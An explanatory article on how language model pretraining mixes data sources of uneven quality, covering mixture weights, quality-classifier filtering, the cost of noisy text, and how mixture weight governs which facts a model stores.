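# Mixing training data of uneven quality in language model pretraining

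## What a pretraining mixture is and why one objective covers many tasks

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in stages. In pretraining, by far the longest stage, the model processes trillions of short pieces of text from web pages, scientific papers, program code and reference works, and learns to predict each piece from the ones before it. The quality of this text varies widely, and the web holds far more advertising copy than encyclopaedia articles. Developers therefore have to decide how much of each source to include in training, and the resulting combination is called the pretraining mixture.

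The pieces of text are tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum being averaged, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, solely to lower the loss on the current batch of text.

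### The loss of a mixture

Suppose there are m sources. Write Pᵢ for the distribution of text in source i and wᵢ for its mixture weight, the fraction of training tokens that come from it. The weights are never negative and they sum to 1. As Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of the field, the text that the model meets in training then follows the distribution

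P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₘPₘ

An average over a pooled collection equals the weighted average of the averages within each part. So if Lᵢ(θ) is the loss on source i of a model with parameters θ, the loss that training minimises is

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + wₘLₘ(θ)

Each source's weight sets how much errors on that source count towards the total loss. Suppose a change in the parameters would lower the loss on web text by 0.01 and raise the loss on an encyclopaedia by 0.05. In a mixture of 90% web text and 10% encyclopaedia, the total loss changes by −0.009 + 0.005 = −0.004, so training pushes the parameters towards the change. At weights of 80% and 20%, the same change alters the total loss by −0.008 + 0.010 = +0.002, so training pushes them away from it.

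Lᵢ measures only how well the model predicts the text of source i, so the model is trained to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones. Developers ultimately want a model that does well on a separate test, rather than one that minimizes L(θ), and they choose the mixture weights with that test in mind. This creates two nested problems. Training finds the best parameters for given mixture weights, and the developer looks for the mixture weights whose trained model scores best on the test. Solving the outer problem directly would require a full training run for every candidate mixture, so in practice developers approximate the solution.

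### Tasks without labels, and tasks with them

Radford and colleagues argued in 2019 that predicting text involves many skills. They described performing a task as estimating p(output | input), and a system that handles several tasks must estimate p(output | input, task). A single string of text can contain all three parts, such as an instruction to translate, an English sentence, and its French translation. A model that predicts this string token by token has to predict the French sentence from the instruction and the English sentence. The ordinary loss therefore includes a translation system's loss, computed on the French tokens, and a model with the lowest possible loss on the whole string would also have the lowest possible loss on the translation.

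Such strings occur naturally in web text. For example, a page may quote a politician in French and then translate the remark into English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, described varied text as containing "naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks". To collect these demonstrations, Radford and colleagues gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least three upvotes' worth of karma, about 8 million documents or 40 gigabytes of text. They then tested GPT-2 on tasks they had not specifically trained it to do.

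GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets, but its results on other tasks were weak. Adding "TL;DR:" after a news article raised its summaries' scores by 6.4 points, which still left them barely ahead of three sentences picked at random from the article. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. Translation is the most instructive case because the training text contained so little French. The team had removed non-English pages, and a language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the remaining text, roughly one part in 4,000, so errors on French added almost nothing to the loss. GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when translating from French into English, the main language in its training text. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating from English into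 French, slightly worse than looking up each word in a bilingual word list.

That pattern fits the formula better than it fits the argument about the lowest possible loss, which holds only at the minimum. No real model reaches that minimum, and GPT-2 was still underfitting its training text. A model with unlimited capacity and data would predict correctly in every context, and the mixture weights would matter only where the context left the source unclear. What a real model learns well depends partly on how much each kind of text contributes to the loss.

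Later in 2019, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues made the training tasks explicit in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They trained their model, T5, on labelled tasks (translation, summarisation, question answering, classification) rewritten so that both input and output were text, each with a prefix such as "translate English to German:". Unlabelled web text supplied one more task, restoring pieces removed from a passage. They observed that once every task has this form, multi-task learning "simply corresponds to mixing data sets together", and the difficulty becomes choosing the proportions.

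They compared several rules for setting them. Proportional sampling draws from each dataset according to its size, but the unlabelled text was orders of magnitude larger than anything else and would have crowded out the rest. They therefore counted no dataset as larger than a limit K. With eₘ examples in task m, its sampling rate is

rₘ = min(eₘ, K) / Σₙ min(eₙ, K)

Temperature-scaled sampling raises each rate to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 1 the rates don't change, and as T grows they approach equality. If one dataset has 1% of the examples and another has 99%, the smaller one gets about 9% of the training at T = 2 and about 20% at T = 3.33. Multilingual models use this rule to give languages with little data a larger share of the training. The survey by Chen and colleagues lists T = 1.43 for mBERT and T = 3.33 for XLM-R, both widely used multilingual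 models.

| How Raffel and colleagues trained the 220-million-parameter model | GLUE (language understanding) | English to French (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain on web text, then fine-tune on each task separately | 83.3 | 39.8 |
| All tasks at once, equal rates | 76.1 | 34.3 |
| All tasks at once, proportional, K = 2¹⁹ | 81.4 | 36.3 |
| All tasks at once, proportional, K = 2²¹ | 79.8 | 37.2 |
| All tasks at once, temperature T = 2 | 81.9 | 36.7 |
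| Pretrain on all tasks (K = 2¹⁹), then fine-tune on each | 83.1 | 39.8 |

Sampling the datasets at equal rates worked worst, probably because the model overfitted the small datasets and saw too little of the large ones. An intermediate value of K was best for most tasks, but English to French translation, which had a huge dataset, kept improving as its share rose. No single set of proportions suited every task, even though Raffel and colleagues let each task use whichever saved version of the model performed best on it. Fine-tuning on the individual task afterwards recovered most of the lost performance.

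GPT-2 and T5 illustrate the two senses in which pretraining is multi-task learning. Developers set the weight of translation directly in T5, while in GPT-2 it depends on how much translation the training text happens to contain, so they can change it only indirectly, by changing the sources.

### Share, weight and passes

People often run together how much of a source exists, how much of it goes into training and how often the model sees it. A source's natural share is its size divided by the size of all the sources available, Nᵢ/N. Its mixture weight wᵢ is a decision. In a run of R tokens, as Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) define it in *Olmix*, the model trains on wᵢR tokens from source i, and the number of passes over the source follows:

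passes = wᵢR / Nᵢ

If a training run of 10 trillion tokens gives a weight of 0.05 to a source of 50 billion tokens, the model trains on 500 billion tokens from that source, or ten passes over it. If the full collection holds 20 trillion tokens, the source's natural share is 0.25%, so the developer has upsampled it twentyfold. The model makes ten passes rather than twenty because the run is only half as long as the collection. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, the same weight would give a single pass. A report that a model's data was "5% encyclopaedia" therefore doesn't show whether the model trained on each article once or many times, and repetition has its own drawbacks.

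Few developers of large models publish enough to calculate all three numbers, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives token counts for both the collection and the final mixture of a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The shares and average passes below are ratios of those counts.

| Source in Olmo 3 pretraining | Tokens available | Natural share | Mixture weight | Average passes |
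|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Program code (Stack-Edu) | 137 billion | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages (FineMath) | 34.1 billion | 0.37% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 0.23% | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |
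| Total | 9.31 trillion | 100% | 100% | 0.64 |

The web pages are the large, rough source, even after filtering and deduplication cut them from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The PDFs are also numerous and had to be converted to plain text by software, though most come from academic sites. The code and mathematics sources are small and curated. Stack-Edu contains code with educational value, FineMath contains pages that a classifier scored at least 3 out of 4, and both get several times their natural share. Developers have customarily upsampled Wikipedia as a source of good text, but here it keeps its natural share, and the model does not complete even one pass through it. The loss formula gives a web token and a Wikipedia token the same weight, but web text as a whole outweighs Wikipedia about 1,800 to one.

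The number of passes also varies widely among web documents, around the average of 0.55. Ettinger and colleagues ranked web documents within each topic by a quality score and repeated higher-scoring documents more often. In their example, the lowest 40% are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. It is therefore hard to tell from the web's overall weight which pages the model saw.

### The stages of training

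Pretraining on this mixture ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens and was followed by mid-training, a much shorter stage on better and more specialised data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised text with general text. *ReMiT* (2026) also identifies the stage by a learning rate that falls from its plateau to nearly zero. The learning rate sets how far each batch of text moves the parameters. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the mid-training mixture usually gives less weight to low-quality text and more to text dense in knowledge.

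For Olmo 3, this stage took 100 billion tokens. Selected Common Crawl pages fell to 22.5% of the mixture, synthetic mathematics rose to about 19%, and code made up another 20%. The mixture also included labelled tasks like those in T5, with 5 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of language tasks written as instructions with answers. Ettinger and colleagues had kept such data out of pretraining because there is too little of it to matter at that scale, and because it affects test scores so strongly that it would make other sources harder to compare. The figures support the first reason, since 5 billion tokens would have been 0.08% of the pretraining mixture but are 5% of the mid-training one. The later stage therefore gives errors on these tasks about sixty times as much weight in the training loss, without repeating any documents.

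Keeping some general text in the blend seems to help. Liu and colleagues trained small models (70 and 160 million parameters) on web text, then either added code at a weight of 20% partway through or switched to code alone. After fine-tuning on Python, the blended models did better on both Python and ordinary web text. The blend began much earlier than the switch, however, so timing may explain part of the gap. In a model of 1 billion parameters, the 20% blend lowered the loss on Python after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888, compared with training on web text throughout, but barely changed the loss on web text, from 3.075 to 3.070.

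After mid-training, Olmo 3 went through another short stage on long documents, and then post-training. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and, in most commercial models, refuses harmful requests. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, which is still next-token prediction, but on a far smaller and narrower dataset. Later steps train on preferences between pairs of answers, or use reinforcement learning with rewards for good answers. The weighted sum of prediction losses no longer applies to these later steps.

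## What data quality means and when filtering helps

Mixture weights apply only to the text left after selection, which for Olmo 3 was a small fraction of the original web crawl. A quality filter is a rule or classifier used to choose which documents to keep. "Quality" can mean at least six different properties, and a document can have one without the others.

| Property | Meaning | How developers estimate it |
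|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | Intact text, without menus, garbled characters or repeated lines | Rules about symbols, sentence length and repetition |
| Information density | Much to learn per token | A language model grades depth of reasoning or educational level |
| Factual accuracy | True statements | A language model grades correctness or compares the text with known answers |
| Resemblance to a reference text | Similarity to a chosen collection, such as Wikipedia | A classifier learns to tell the collection from ordinary web pages |
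| Harmlessness | No abuse or dangerous instructions | Toxicity classifiers and word lists |
| Benefit to a target | Better scores on a chosen test after training on the text | Training runs with and without it |

A document can be high quality by one measure and low quality by another. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) includes a page advertising a worksheet on binary code. The page recommends the worksheet for homework but explains nothing about binary code. A classifier for educational quality gave it 4.17 out of 5, so it resembles educational text despite containing little information. A review of a cup of chocolate tea scored only 0.52, though it is clean, harmless and presumably accurate. An encyclopaedia-style article could be clean and close to the reference text but wrongly name Copenhagen as the capital of France.

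### How a classifier filter works

Most pipelines start with simple rules. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes the stages behind DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered public dataset. The rules keep pages that are probably in English, remove pages with too many repeated lines or phrases, and require at least two common English words such as "the" or "with". These and similar rules leave about 13% of the raw text. Deduplication and a classifier then reduce it to about 2%.

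*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025; first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*) describes how the classifier stage works. The developer picks a small reference collection. For DCLM, this combined OpenHermes, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Software turns each document into a list of numbers, and the developer trains a classifier to tell reference documents from ordinary web pages, using equal numbers of each. The classifier then scores every web page, and the developer keeps the top fraction.

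An ideal classifier of this kind gives document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of the document in the reference collection and on the web. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. Suppose forum answers make up 5% of the reference collection and 4% of the web, and worked exercises make up 1% of the collection and 0.1% of the web. Forum answers score 0.56 and exercises score 0.91. The filter prefers the exercises, although forum answers are five times as common in the reference collection.

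FineWeb-Edu, another public dataset, uses grades instead of a reference collection. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model graded a sample of web pages, giving each up to five points. A page gets one point for basic information on an educational topic, and reaches three if it suits school use and introduces key concepts coherently. The top grades require material simple enough for schoolchildren, so a dense and accurate research article would lose points. A classifier with 110 million parameters then learned to reproduce the grades, because running the large model over the whole web would take too much compute. Pages that score below three are usually removed.

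Even small classifiers can take a lot of compute to run on a pretraining corpus. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a language model for end devices, uses fastText, a simpler and much faster type of classifier. Its examples of good text were instruction data, educational materials, synthetic textbook passages and pages that a language model had scored above 4.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much such scores depend on style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in Wikipedia's style, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. The tea review rose from 0.52 to 2.76, just below the cut-off, and a post inviting readers to reply with a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The new style moved 6 to 7% of documents from rejected to accepted. The model may also have altered some content, so these figures only approximate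 the effect of style.

The large model's grades seem to account for part of the problem. Students who graded 100 of the documents using the same instructions gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the model did, though the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most when rewritten. The preference for a formal style can also exclude other good writing. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that classifier filters may remove high-quality dialect and colloquial text.

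### Whether quality is a single ranking

The usual argument for filtering assumes that documents can be ranked on a single scale from good to bad, that training on the worse ones hurts the model's performance, and that the same documents are worth dropping regardless of model size or training length. If all three assumptions hold, a developer can score web documents once, keep the highest-scoring ones and train every model on them.

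Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether classifier scores measure quality in any general sense. They trained 350-million-parameter models on web text passed through increasingly strict filters, using several reference collections. Stricter filtering mostly raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. If the filter worked by selecting text like the reference collection, the models should also have become better at predicting that collection, but for most collections their loss on it fell at first and then rose. With two collections, the strictest filters left models worse at predicting the reference text than a model trained on the unfiltered web.

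Because the score uses a ratio, a reference document that looks like ordinary web text gets a low score, so the filter favours only part of the reference collection. When the researchers split one collection into ten parts by score, stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top tenth and sharply raised it on the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also closest to the science questions. Fine-tuning a model with 1.3 billion parameters on that tenth improved its answers, while fine-tuning on the whole collection didn't.

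They also compared the classifier with a method designed to match the reference collection's distribution. When the reference was a collection of instructions and answers, the matching method gave a lower loss on that collection, but the classifier gave better test scores. In another experiment, they filtered the web to build a large reference set, then used that set to filter the web again. A model trained on the first set reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the top 1% after the second round reached 53.8%. Both sets were large enough to train on without repetition, so a shortage of text can't explain the gap. Classifier filtering improves scores on these tests mainly by removing text unlike them.

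Nait Saada and colleagues then proposed a stricter test of quality. Clean text counts as better than dirty text if a model trained on the clean text predicts the dirty text at least as well as a model trained on the dirty text itself:

L(θ_clean, dirty) ≤ L(θ_dirty, dirty)

With perfect training, nothing could beat learning directly from the text in the test, though other data could tie with it. In practice, clean text can be easier to learn from. One experiment compared datasets with different shares of documents whose words were in random order. Training on datasets with fewer scrambled documents generally improved predictions even on datasets with more of them, except when the training text contained none. Datasets ranked by the classifier showed no such pattern. A high classifier score therefore indicates that a document suits certain tests, but not that it's better to learn from in general.

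The best ranking also depends on which skill the developer wants. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) used a web collection that a combination of three classifiers had sorted into 200 levels of quality. They labelled documents for other properties, including how long the information stays useful. From levels 191 to 199, they kept only pages that assumed some education, involved several steps of reasoning and would never go out of date, which left about 10% of the text.

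Models trained on this selection did better at advanced mathematics and programming than models trained on unfiltered text from level 200, the top level. Their loss on correct answers was 10.9% lower for advanced mathematics problems and 13.7% lower for programming, but about 4% higher on MMLU, a broad exam that includes law and history. Selections from levels 150 to 190, which many pipelines discard, also beat the top level on programming by 11 to 12%.

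The comparison somewhat favours the lower levels, because the top level had no such selection. When the researchers removed time-sensitive pages from level 200, models trained on it improved too. Still, the reversal on MMLU is hard to reconcile with a single ranking, because pages about local laws or recent events are poor material for mathematics but useful for an exam on law and society.

### What poor text costs

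Poor text can harm a model by taking up training steps that better text could have used, or by teaching the model something that makes its other predictions worse. Filtering prevents both harms, but if a developer has training steps to spare, only the second would be a reason to filter.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, put quality into a formula for the loss. A scaling law is an equation fitted to many training runs that predicts loss from their size. They extended the widely used Chinchilla law of 2022 to

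L(N, D, Q) = A/Nᵅ + B/(DᵝQᵞ) + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains no matter how large the model and dataset are, and the other constants come from the fit. Q lies between 0 and 1, and for corrupted text it can be 1 minus the fraction of corrupted tokens. At Q = 1, the equation becomes the original law.

According to this formula, D tokens of quality Q are worth as much as D × Q^(γ/β) clean tokens. If γ equals β, corrupting 20% of the tokens does the same damage as removing 20% of them. That damage is small because extra data brings diminishing returns. With β = 0.28, as in the version of the Chinchilla law that Subramanyam and colleagues quote, this corruption raises the middle term by about 6% and the total loss by a smaller percentage.

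False information can do much more harm than useless text that only takes up space. For a two-class classifier, a standard result holds that if a share η of the labels is wrong, the useful amount of data is multiplied by (1 − 2η)². With 10% of labels wrong, the factor is 0.64, so the errors are as harmful as losing 36% of the data. Language modelling is a different problem, but the same distinction should apply, since a model can ignore gibberish more easily than a plausible false sentence.

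Subramanyam and colleagues tested their law by adding seven levels of noise to translation data and web text at three dataset sizes. Loss changed predictably with Q, and moderate corruption did limited harm. However, because Q and N appear in separate terms, the law can't account for any effect of model size on whether a small clean dataset beats a large rough one. It also treats quality as a single number, which the results on mathematics and law make doubtful.

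Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, measured how much training on text with no information harms a language model. They trained 124-million-parameter models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 8 billion tokens of web text mixed with tokens drawn at random. When random tokens made up 5% of the data, loss on clean text rose by 0.2%. At 20%, it rose by only about 1%. Part of this small rise came from having fewer training steps on clean text, since the gap shrank when the researchers compared models trained on equal amounts of it.

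The paper attributes the result to the lack of overlap between the two kinds of text. A string of random tokens almost never occurs in normal writing, so a model can learn to predict random tokens without changing its predictions for normal text. Loss on the random tokens also fell very slowly, which suggests that the models used little of their capacity to memorise them.

Loss did not capture every effect of noise. The researchers used the trained models' internal representations to classify short texts on four tasks, and average accuracy stayed at about 71% with 20% random tokens in the training data. Noise drawn from a narrow band of the vocabulary raised the loss less than uniform noise when each made up 5% of the data, but it lowered a linear classifier's average accuracy from 71.2% to 69.8%. A small neural network using the same representations showed no drop, so the information was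 probably still there but harder to extract.

### Whether the best filter changes with scale

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the best filter for image-caption models depends on how much computing power is used for training. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and applied a common filter that kept the 10% whose captions best matched their images. When training processed 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond 450 million pairs processed, the unfiltered collection gave better results. By then, the filtered run had used each of its pairs about 35 times, and further repeats added little.

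Other filters followed the same pattern. Keeping only the top 10 to 20% of the data worked best in short runs, while a looser cut-off was better in the longest runs. Goyal and colleagues concluded that developers should choose the filter and the length of training together. Their models learned to match pictures with captions rather than to predict the next token, and trained for many more passes over the data than language models usually do.

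Mohri and colleagues asked whether a language model trained with enough computing power needs filtered training data. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it.

| Version | Share of text kept | Tokens left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 670 million |
| Common English words required | 50.4% | 338 million |
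| Repetitive pages removed | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

For each version, the researchers looked for the lowest loss achievable with any combination of model size and training length. This measures how much a model can learn from a dataset when compute is unlimited, so the best dataset by this measure may not be the best for a fixed amount of compute. Across all the experiments, the models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters, and the number of passes over the data varied widely. The researchers measured loss on three other collections: general web text, FineWeb-Edu pages and synthetic textbook-style writing. None of these was raw web text, so the tests gave the unfiltered version no obvious advantage.

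With little computing power, the unfiltered text gave worse results than all five filtered versions. After 100 billion tokens, the smallest model trained on it still had not matched the results from the four looser filters and seemed unlikely ever to do so. In models with about 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text overtook all five filtered versions after enough training, and it did so earlier in larger models. The best result, a loss of 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered text. Results on question-answering tests were noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

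DCLM-Baseline left only 14 million tokens, very few for models of this size, so scarcity alone might explain why that version did worse. Mohri and colleagues tested this by increasing the DCLM-Baseline version to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. Training on the unfiltered text still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. That makes the result more convincing, although the unfiltered sample was still almost seven times as large. The discarded pages therefore contained something worth learning, though a discarded page may still be less useful than one that passed the filter.

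The researchers then added junk to the sample. Some of it was random strings made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters, and the rest was extra web documents with their words in random order. At most, there was eight times as much scrambled text as original text.

Both kinds of junk hurt the model with 15 million parameters, but the gaps closed as models grew. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion tokens of training, every dataset with scrambled documents except the one with the highest dose gave a lower loss than the original sample. Scrambled text still shows which words occur together. For example, a jumbled sentence about the capital of France contains both "France" and "Paris". The extra documents also covered subjects missing from the sample. The benefit may also come partly from less repetition, because a run of fixed length passes over the original documents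 fewer times when other text is mixed in. The scrambled documents did worsen predictions of a document's first token, because no earlier text shows whether the document is scrambled.

The results for random strings agree with those of Ru and colleagues, whose models lost about 1% with 20% random tokens. Mohri and colleagues add that the harm depends on model size, which the law with a quality term doesn't account for. They suggest that a large enough model can handle poor text with parts that don't affect its predictions on good text, and they prove this for a simple linear model. Neither experiment is a good guide to the effect of misleading text, because random strings are easy to recognise and a false article can look just like a true one.

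### How far away the crossing point is

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny beside the 240 trillion in the version of Common Crawl that Mohri and colleagues used, so they repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on larger samples. A model with 1 billion parameters began to do better on the unfiltered text after roughly one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. A model with 80 million parameters eventually did better on unfiltered text with the smallest sample, but did not with the largest. The model size at which filtering stops helping therefore grows with the size of the collection.

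They extended this trend to the full 240 trillion tokens twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the data. Both estimates of the crossing point were near 10³⁰ FLOP (arithmetic operations), about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or so that they estimate for the largest known pretraining runs. They also cite a forecast that training runs could reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

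Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOP would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for about 42 passes over the whole collection. With four passes, the same compute would require a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Both fitted trends are very regular, but they come from samples of at most 10 billion tokens and have to hold for a collection 24,000 times as large, so the 10³⁰ figure mainly indicates that the crossing point lies far beyond current training runs.

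Several other conditions limit the result. All the models were dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may react differently to poor data. The researchers kept the mixture fixed during training, gave no source extra weight, and didn't test whether the advantage lasts through post-training. The crossing points on larger samples depended on many passes over the same text. After more than about a hundred passes, the loss could start rising again, and the curves might then never cross. The pages dated from before 2023 and probably contained little AI-written text.

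The researchers checked factual accuracy only briefly. They chose exam questions on four subjects, searched the crawl for pages with matching keywords, and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least ten to one in every subject. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In medical genetics, the averages were 2.80 and 0.23. But the method favoured questions with rare and distinctive keywords, so it is weak evidence about subjects where false claims are popular.

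### When filtering pays

When a run has a limited budget and plenty of filtered text is available, filtering helps because each poor page would replace a better one. DCLM-Baseline contains about 3.8 trillion tokens. A run of 5.9 trillion tokens, the length of Olmo 3's pretraining, would go through it about one and a half times, far less repetition than it took for the filtered image data to lose its usefulness. A run of 60 trillion tokens would need about 16 passes, and a looser filter might then do better. There is a further reason to filter when training small models, since poor text harmed them most in the experiments of Mohri and colleagues.

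The right filter also depends on what the model is for. A developer who wants a model for mathematics can drop news and local information, but a general assistant needs that material. Any filter that favours an encyclopaedic style may also remove dialect and informal writing, and adding computing power won't restore what the filter has removed.

Filtering for truth requires a filter that can recognise it. Suppose a share p of the pages on some question give the right answer, and a filter keeps a share t of the right pages and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of right pages afterwards is

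pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Filtering raises the share of correct pages only if it keeps a larger fraction of the correct pages than of the incorrect ones. If 90% of the pages are correct and the filter keeps 2% of both kinds, the share stays at 90%. If it keeps 2% of the correct pages and 1% of the incorrect ones, the share rises to about 95%. Mohri and colleagues derive the same condition for filtering to help in a simple model of prediction. Current classifier scores give little assurance that a filter meets this condition, because rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score without making it more accurate. A very strict filter may also remove every page about a rare subject, so that the model can't learn about it.

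## How sources compete for a model's capacity

A model can learn nothing from a page on a rare subject even if the page passes every filter. Its fixed number of parameters can hold only a limited amount of information, and a large web collection always contains more. Training lowers the weighted loss, so the model tends to store the information that lowers that loss most. In some experiments, a model learned almost none of the facts in a source that made up a fifth of its training text, even after thousands of passes over that source.

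### How much a model can store

Researchers measure capacity in bits. If a fact can take any of V equally likely values, storing it takes log₂ V bits, so recording which of 200 cities a person was born in takes about 7.6 bits. A model with N parameters of b bits each can't hold more than bN bits, and trained models hold much less. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on artificial facts of the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and estimated that the models store about 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter is compressed to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters holds 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

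*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this with a 2025 estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, and gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

The 2-bit figure comes from training on facts alone, where the number of facts a model stores grows in proportion to its size. Mixing web text into the training data can make this growth no longer proportional.

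### Choosing by marginal value

Suppose a model with capacity M uses m₁ bits for one source and m₂ bits for another. Write Fᵢ(m) for the lowest loss that m bits allow on source i. A perfectly trained model would have the split that minimises

w₁F₁(m₁) + w₂F₂(m₂), with m₁ + m₂ no larger than M

The marginal value of capacity for a source is how much the total loss falls when that source gets one more unit of capacity. It equals the source's mixture weight times the fall in the source's own loss. Suppose a mixture consists of web text and a collection of biographies, and one more unit would lower the loss on web text by 0.002 or the loss on the biographies by 0.01. If biographies make up 10% of the mixture, the unit lowers the total loss by 0.0018 when used for web text and by 0.001 when used for biographies, so it goes to web text. At 20%, the reductions are 0.0016 and 0.002, so it goes to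 biographies.

The problem resembles filling a knapsack with divisible goods, where the best method is to pack whatever has the highest value per kilogram until the bag is full. Training doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but the theory assumes that a model trained for long enough ends up close to the same result.

As a model devotes more capacity to web text, each additional unit helps less, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. In a list of unrelated facts that all appear equally often, every fact is equally useful to store, so if the first isn't worth storing, none of them are.

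### The biography experiments

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, using biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, so a model could know these facts only by memorising them. Each time a biography appeared in training, its five sentences were in a new order, each in one of five wordings. The researchers mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the openly available Pythia designs. To test recall, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only the exact answer, which random guessing would produce 0.44% of the time.

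The models had more than enough capacity to store the facts. The five answers in a biography amount to about 46 bits, so 320,000 biographies need roughly 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters could store 140 million bits. Yet after 32 billion tokens of training, a model of this size recalled almost nothing unless biographies made up more than a quarter of the mixture.

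| Mixture weight of the biographies | Facts recalled by the 70-million-parameter model (mean of three runs) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 15% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Accuracy rose even more abruptly for a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, from near zero at a weight of 30% to about 80% at 40%. At a fixed weight, accuracy also stayed near zero as models grew, then quickly rose above 60% once they passed a critical size, which was smaller at higher weights. The loss on the biographies changed sharply too, so the pattern doesn't come just from counting exact answers.

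Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also showed a threshold, but their runs used only 20,000 and 10,000 biographies and lasted only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively, so they are weaker evidence about fully trained large models. Cost also kept the researchers from repeating most runs with different random seeds.

Longer training did not make up for a low weight in two experiments by Gu and colleagues. They trained the 70-million-parameter model at a weight of 20% for 512 billion tokens, 16 times as long as before. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near zero. Training the 410-million-parameter model four times as long at the same weight also failed, with each biography appearing about 200 times.

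In another set of runs, the researchers kept the number of passes over the biographies constant at roughly 400. They trained the smaller model for 64, 32 and 16 billion tokens, with the biographies weighted at 20%, 40% and 80%, respectively. Accuracy was 0.5%, 39.7% and 87.1%. The longest run did worst because more other text came between one appearance of a biography and the next.

Above a weight of 40%, training time was roughly inversely proportional to the weight, as it would be if each fact needed a fixed number of appearances. Below 40%, training time rose much faster as the weight fell, and at 25% it was more than twice what an exponential curve fitted to the higher weights predicted.

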